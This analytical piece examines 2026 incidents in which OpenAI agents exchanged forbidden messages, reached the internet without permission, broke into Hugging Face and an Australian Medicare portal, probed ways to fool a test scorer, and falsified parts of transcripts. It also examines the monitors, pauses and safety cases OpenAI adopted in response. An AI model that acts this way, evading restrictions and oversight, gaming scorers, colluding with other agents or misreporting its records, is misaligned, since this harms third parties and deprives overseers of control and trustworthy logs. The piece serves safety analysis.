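OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to keep following its instructions through long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, and gave staff a better view of what the model was doing. To check these changes, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

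One of those minor actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage, but only because it timed out. An aviation safety investigator would probably treat that as a near miss and ask what the command could have done on a more important machine.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. That is encouraging, but the post doesn't give the number of sessions. Even if there had been 1,000 sessions without a serious evasion, the rate could still be as high as three in 1,000 by the rule of three.

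This was nevertheless a careful use of deploy-and-patch. Few people had access, OpenAI could stop the model, and OpenAI tested the repair before letting staff use the model again. The post concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". On the day the post appeared, OpenAI's investigators found evidence that other agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

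### The repair that failed before the Hugging Face attack

The warnings had begun in May, when OpenAI was training new research models on tasks that agents were supposed to do without contacting one another. Some agents found they could leave messages in a service they all used to get software. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

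On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which were using the shared service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later the service failed because the agents had sent so much traffic.

OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the route it knew about, revoked the agents' credentials and told the service's developer about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to exchange messages and another way onto the internet.

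The repair fixed a weakness in the software around the agents, and may have done so well, but it didn't change what the agents had learned in training. They were still looking for ways around their restrictions, so when one route was closed, they mostly tried another. The leaders responsible for the repair also didn't know how significant the messages were, although other people in the company had seen them.

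Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, copied four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only after an alarm on 19 July about agents intruding into OpenAI's own systems. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

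### How OpenAI and METR explain the attack

OpenAI let outsiders examine the attack while it was still investigating it itself. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

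OpenAI and METR emphasize different motives for the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls attempts to find solutions online a primary driver, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but they inferred from a published paper that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI also describes this reasoning. Both accounts agree that OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so what the agents sought by attacking another company couldn't have improved their scores.

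If agents are stealing answers, OpenAI can hide the answers better, but that won't remove any motive to deceive the scorer. Agents with that motive may try to deceive the next scorer too.

OpenAI names four patterns behind the attack: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, forbidden communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It has good evidence for persistence. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

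OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they had no reason to access, and were sometimes rewarded for it. OpenAI thinks the forbidden messages came from training that taught agents to cooperate using an approved tool.

METR didn't investigate how training produced the behaviour, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question, along with OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. METR can confirm much of what the agents did and how they reasoned about it, but OpenAI's explanation of the cause rests on the company's own work, and any judgement of the repair depends on that explanation being right.

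METR's investigation had other limits. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The researchers relied heavily on AI, including one of the two models involved in the attack, to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

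METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in what looked like small tests of a way to fool the scorer. It can't rule out larger falsifications that it missed. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two are describing different records. Therac-25 investigators struggled because the machine kept too few records, but it didn't alter the ones it kept.

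OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as "an outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events. The exact combination may well have been rare, but agents had been exchanging forbidden messages since May, more than a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved, and a different agent had broken into an Australian government website in June.

### The Medicare portal and 84 days of delay

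That agent was trying to answer a question about medical spending in Australia as part of an internal test. On 18 June 2026, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it searched its old records after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the company had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, at least 29 days later. That is nearly twice the 15 days that the EU and California usually allow for reporting the serious AI incidents their laws cover.

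The message went to a public inbox for security tips. Staff first noticed it a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The portal's operator could have begun looking for the weakness as soon as it knew where to look, although checking before notifying has some merit, because a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned to notify people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents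 by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself.

The first 55 days may have done more harm than the next 29, because the breach happened 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed the breach the week it happened, it would have known that an agent under test could break into a third party's systems while looking for an answer, and it could have stopped similar tests before the attack.

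By the October hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. It was searching its records back to November 2025, which cost more than $500,000 a day. It had also begun monitoring models in real time during training tests. Kwon said this had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than the earlier 84 days, though it is only one case.

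### The pauses of August and September

After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the main model involved and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Axios reported in August that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also moved staff to security and safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted the large run on 28 August.

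The repairs went much further than those of early July. OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and began training agents to stop and ask when a task is impossible. It also extended its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work. That monitoring had not covered the July tests. If staff receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

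OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitor using what it learned from that attack, so a new kind of failure would be a harder test. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June people received one, correctly traced it to the agents and left the test running. The 30-minute rule addresses that mistake more directly than a better monitor would.

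On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run got past the internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported that month. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them that involved software tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

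In September, an agent still got past a barrier that OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening. The incident was far milder than the one in July, so the August repairs may still have helped.

Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI could have released it with extra monitoring and corrected it in use, but by holding it back, the company accepted that some failures are too serious to discover after release.

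### Why agents are harder to patch than cars

**A correction can change more than the behaviour it targets.** Waymo's engineers could change the priority a car gives to a stopped school bus, but OpenAI mostly changes behaviour by retraining the whole model. What the model learns can then carry over to situations nobody had in mind. In 2025, a score meant to make ChatGPT more helpful contributed to its flattery. In 2026, training agents to cooperate on shared tasks apparently also taught some of them to cooperate on forbidden tasks. A developer that trains agents to give up on impossible tasks should also check whether they now give up on difficult ones.

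There is no agreed way to count exposure for agents. Cars' exposure can be measured in miles, though imperfectly, but an agent's task can last a minute or several days. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test. If there were 30,000, the 700 attackers were about 2% of them. Among the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. An analyst could also count the whole episode as a single failure. All three descriptions are accurate, but they would give very different failure rates.

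The searches for past incidents have the same problem. OpenAI's review found 100 affected organisations among billions of runs, but most of those runs may have been short tasks with no way to reach an outside system, so the overall rate may understate the risk from runs that could reach one. Pan and colleagues use accounts of AI incidents only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. They want public registries that record how many systems are in use and how many hours or tool calls they have run. Until developers publish figures like these, there will be little data for growth models.

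**Copies of a model can fail together.** Several Waymo cars drove into the same construction zone because they ran the same software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also recruited one another. If each of the 1,200 agents exchanging messages had joined independently with a 2% chance, about 24 would have taken part, but 700 did. Some agents refused and a few tried to obstruct the others, but too few to stop the attack.

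This also weakens safeguards in which one model checks another. Suppose an agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 tasks, and a monitoring model misses one violation in 100. If their errors are independent, a violation gets through once in 100,000 tasks. But if the monitor has similar blind spots and misses half the violations, one gets through every 2,000 tasks. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents based on the same model often failed together, so engineers can't simply multiply their failure rates.

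**A model may behave differently during a test.** The agents in July reasoned at length about the scorer and adapted their actions to what they thought it would check, whereas a car doesn't brake differently because it has inferred that an engineer is scoring it. OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. Even so, if an agent behaves well when it expects a check, a good test result is weaker evidence of how it will behave when it expects none.

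The difference can also make a model look worse in tests than in use. OpenAI later repeated the cybersecurity test with its customer products' instructions and software, and found that the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than 100-fold. This is good evidence that customers were at much less risk than the July attack might suggest. It also means that a model's safety record in one setting is a poor guide to its safety in another.

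### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that frontier training, the training of the most capable models, should continue only if a safety case supports it. Waymo uses safety cases to decide on software releases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also treats them as arguments about whether a system is safe to deploy. OpenAI's proposal would apply them earlier, to a model's training rather than its release.

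That reverses the order of deploy-and-patch, because a developer would have to show in advance why a failure during training couldn't do serious harm, instead of running the model and correcting whatever went wrong. The incidents of 2026 suggest the developer would have to show that agents can't reach outside systems even if they try, that monitors will detect an attempt in time, and that someone with the authority to stop the run will do so.

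Training changes the model every day, so evidence about the model's behaviour would be less useful. A safety case for training therefore has to rely mainly on the barriers and people around the model, which change more slowly.

Reviewers could still have approved the July test on the basis of a weak safety case. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the agents combined flaws that nobody knew about. The company now wants several independent barriers, so that breaking one doesn't give access to everything else. A reviewer should check whether the barriers are independent, because two that rely on the same service can fail together, much as two programs can fail on the same difficult input.

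Somebody also has to judge the argument, and a developer losing time and money during a pause has a strong reason to accept its own case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has urged companies to keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and to have independent researchers investigate the worst incidents, or at least review the findings. Those investigations would cover how training produced the behaviour, which METR couldn't examine at OpenAI.

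OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had similar trouble. In July 2026, the Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published that August, that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The company also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and told the October hearing that it had found none.

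In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. How much this helps will depend on what the evaluators can see and whom they can tell. If outside evaluators with access to OpenAI's alerts had been there on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, they could have asked why the test was still running.
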